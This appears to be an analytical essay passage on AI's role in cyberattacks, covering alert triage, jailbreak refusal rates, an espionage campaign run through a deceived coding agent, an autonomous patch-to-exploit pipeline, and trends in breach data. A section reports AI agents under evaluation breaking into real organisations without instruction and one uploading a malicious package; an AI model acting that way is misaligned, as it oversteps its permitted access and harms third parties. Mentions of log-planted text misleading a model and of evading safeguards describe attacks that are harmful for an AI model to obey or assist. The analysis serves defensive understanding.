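Detection helps only if someone acts on it before the attack is over. A security team that reviews its alerts once each working day would often be too late for an attack that takes 15 hours, and nearly always too late for one that takes five. Faster defence probably needs automation too, but the evidence on how well automated defence works is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor whose AI system was correct in 80% of the cases it flagged as intrusions over 120 days of real use. In another study, a system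 for sorting alerts missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from an attack.

Missing 40% of alerts may be tolerable if the attacker sets off many of them. If each miss were independent, an intruder who set off five alerts would escape notice only about 1% of the time. But a system that misjudges one alert is likely to misjudge similar ones, and attackers can influence what it reads. Lbath and colleagues mention an experiment in which text planted in a log misled the model examining it.

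AISI also turned off the safeguards that make the models refuse to help with attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one request through. But a whole attack needs many requests, and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky and limits them more strictly. These obstacles are substantial for someone using OpenAI's service, but someone running an open-weight model doesn't face them.

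### Campaigns against real targets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. A group that Anthropic believes works for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers deceived the model about the purpose of its tasks. Anthropic estimates that agents did 80% to 90% of the work, including scanning networks, writing exploits, trying stolen passwords and sorting through the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved a few major decisions in each attack.

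Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims for false positives, as maintainers do with careless bug reports. The group also relied mostly on existing open-source tools. The campaign is better evidence that AI could do the work of a team of hackers than that it could do anything such a team could not.

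In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit held by an attacker that Google believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented this. Later that year, a criminal group broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a team of AI agents. ITPro quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying that the group carried out a mass exploitation campaign in six hours.

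In September Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that by November it had. Google's analysts found a program called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The program repeatedly compares the code of popular web applications before and after each fix, prompts several language models to identify the flaw and write an exploit, and then runs the exploit. Xiao, Ament and their colleagues had demonstrated this attack on the patch gap in experiments, but exploit_agent runs without human involvement once started.

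The server also held data from victims, mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education, so some of the operator's attacks had worked. But the AI-written exploits may not account for all of the victims, because the server also had scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a website remotely. Google could describe the system only because the operator was careless with the server, and someone more careful could be running a similar one undetected.

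Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to have models analyze published fixes than to have them search for zero-days. There are a finite number of fixes and each one points to a real flaw, so less of the model's work is wasted. Vendors also published far more fixes in 2026 than before, which gives attackers more to analyze.

The largest of these campaigns, by number of victims, used two flaws in print servers from the company PaperCut. Attackers were already exploiting both as zero-days in late August. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day. Another campaign began four days after the disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits. In one case, the attackers went from the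 print server to full administrative control of the organisation's network within minutes.

It's unclear how much AI contributed here. Before 2026, skilled attackers could exploit an important flaw within days of its disclosure, and the attackers in August already had an exploit. AI probably helped most by letting a second group join the attacks so soon.

Other attackers use agents built for legitimate security testing. One used the Cairn framework during a break-in at a US aerospace target. Another spent more than a month scanning organisations in Asia with a modified version of PentAGI. A third framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use Artex.

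According to the NCSC, these frameworks exploit no new kinds of weakness and provide no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. They are valuable because they work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little, especially with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. Irregular likewise found that evasion has lagged behind other skills.

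### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI carried out some of the year's most capable attacks. They spent days to weeks exploiting unknown flaws in other organisations' systems, though nobody had told them to, according to Lbath and colleagues. The targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both Hugging Face and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, confirmed the events. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

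Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that in most of these cases, including OpenAI's, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Anthropic reviewed four of its own incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

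These incidents partly address the objection that cyber ranges are artificial. The agents got into systems that nobody had set up for a test and that had whatever protections and staff real organisations have. The July attack also lasted long enough to suggest that nobody noticed it quickly, or that those who did could not stop it.

We can't calculate a success rate from these incidents, however, because we know which systems the models entered but not how many others they tried and failed to enter. Developers also disclosed most of the cases themselves, and may have missed some. The incidents show that current models can break into some real organisations using previously unknown flaws, but we don't know what share of organisations is vulnerable to this.

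### Other ways in

An attacker who has no software flaw to exploit can still log in with a stolen password, trick an employee into granting access, or break into a supplier whose software or accounts the target trusts. If these alternatives are easy, fixing every exploitable flaw would stop fewer attacks than one might hope.

Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches across a wide range of organisations found that attackers began 22% of breaches by abusing passwords or other credentials and 20% by exploiting a vulnerability. Suppliers or other third parties were involved in 30%. This last figure overlaps with the other two, since an attacker may use a stolen password to get into a supplier and then into its customers.

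Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says that in the second half of 2025 attackers got in through third-party software 44.5% of the time, up from 2.9% in the first half, and through weak or missing credentials 27.2% of the time, down from 47.1%. It was the first time that software had been the more common way in. Most of the attacks used publicly known flaws.

This could reflect a burst of software attacks on top of a steady level of other attacks, rather than attackers abandoning passwords for exploits within six months. The ratio of credential attacks to all other non-software attacks hardly changed (47.1 to 50.0 in the first half, 27.2 to 28.3 in the second). One cause of such a burst may have been React2Shell, the website framework flaw with a reliable exploit, which became public in December 2025. The two software figures may also not measure quite the same thing, because the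 earlier one, in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons*, refers to remote code execution. The data cover only some of Google's customers.

All of this happened before Mythos Preview, so the share of attacks that begin with a software flaw can change greatly for reasons unrelated to AI's skill at finding new flaws.

A shortage of exploitable flaws would restrain some attackers more than others, depending on what they want. An attacker determined to break into one company might have a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw, a 15% chance of getting in with a stolen password and a 10% chance of deceiving an employee. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one method works is about 39%. If the company fixes every exploitable flaw, it falls to 23.5%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how removing the most promising way in may prevent well under half of the successful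 attacks.

The shortage would matter more to someone who wants to break into thousands of organisations at once. An exploit for a widely used product works on every exposed copy without anyone making a mistake, while a password usually gives access to only one organisation and each deception needs a person to fall for it. A worm like Slammer could not have spread by tricking people into revealing their passwords. Compromising a supplier is the closest substitute, because one success can reach many customers. AI models have already made a small start on this. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which other people could have installed it.

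AI also makes it easier to break in without finding a new flaw. The NCSC says that agents can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Like human attackers, agents often take the easiest way in. The models that reached real systems during evaluations mostly used weaknesses like forgotten keys, even though some of them could find new flaws.

Even so, making software flaws scarce would help. A stolen password may open only a restricted account, and the attacker may then need a local flaw to go further. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel showed that such flaws are currently plentiful. Defenders can also make stolen passwords less useful by using login methods that resist deception, such as physical security keys, and by giving each account as little access as possible. Experts widely recommend both, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how much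 they help against these attacks.

### Why haven't recorded attacks risen further?

Google's monthly counts of recorded exploitation rose by about 70% in 2026, but the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled, and the time between disclosure and recorded attack hardly changed. Lbath and colleagues note that no source yet attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. This is surprising if a model can take over a hardened network for $168.

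One possible reason is that defenders are keeping up with the attacks. Lbath and colleagues mention this as one reading of their data, in which defenders handled many more findings at the same pace. If this were the main reason, we should see many attempts and few successes, as happened with PHP2Shell.

However, most of the PHP2Shell attempts failed because the exploits were poor, not because defenders had patched. The backlogs of unfixed reports and uninstalled fixes also count against this explanation, as does the lack of decline in zero-day attacks on the companies with early access to Mythos Preview. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, which implies that many victims did not follow it. Defenders may be stopping attacks on Chrome and a few other closely watched products, but this probably explains little of the wider gap.

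Slow adoption fits the dates better. During most of 2026, the strongest models for this work were available only to selected partners or came with safeguards, and GLM-5.3 did not appear until August. Criminals then needed time to build tools around it, and those who already made money from known flaws and stolen passwords had no urgent reason to change. Some extortion groups may also already lack the people to negotiate with victims and launder payments, in which case more break-ins would not help them.

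Attackers have probably begun adopting AI tools. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that vendors were issuing record numbers of fixes but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays level if attackers are only changing their tools. The NCSC gave no figures, and its staff may have become better at recognising the frameworks. But the rise started within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, and Google's analysts saw their first fully autonomous pipeline in the same period.

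Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, says we can assume that all attackers now use AI in some way. Adoption could still be slow, because "using AI" includes asking a chatbot to translate a deceptive email, which has little in common with running hundreds of agents in search of new flaws.

The records could also miss many attacks, because they count flaws instead of victims. The PaperCut campaign could add at most two entries to the KEV catalogue, however many organisations it hit, and an agent that gets in with a forgotten key adds none. Investigators also often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit.

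This inherent blind spot in the records must explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. A large wave of successful break-ins would eventually lead to stolen data, ransom demands and calls for help, regardless of what the catalogue contains, and the NCSC deals with such incidents directly. Its observers had still seen no comparable rise as late as September. Break-ins by spies might not show up this way, because spies try not to leave such traces.

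Slow adoption therefore seems to be the main reason for the gap until about August 2026. Since then, the limits of the records have probably become more important, because current tools attack known flaws and exposed passwords at scale, which a list of exploited vulnerabilities measures worst. A count of victims, including those whose attackers used no software flaw, would test this. If adoption was the obstacle, that count should rise during the winter even if the number of newly exploited flaws does not. If defenders are stopping the attacks, attempts against decoy machines should rise while the number of victims stays about the same.
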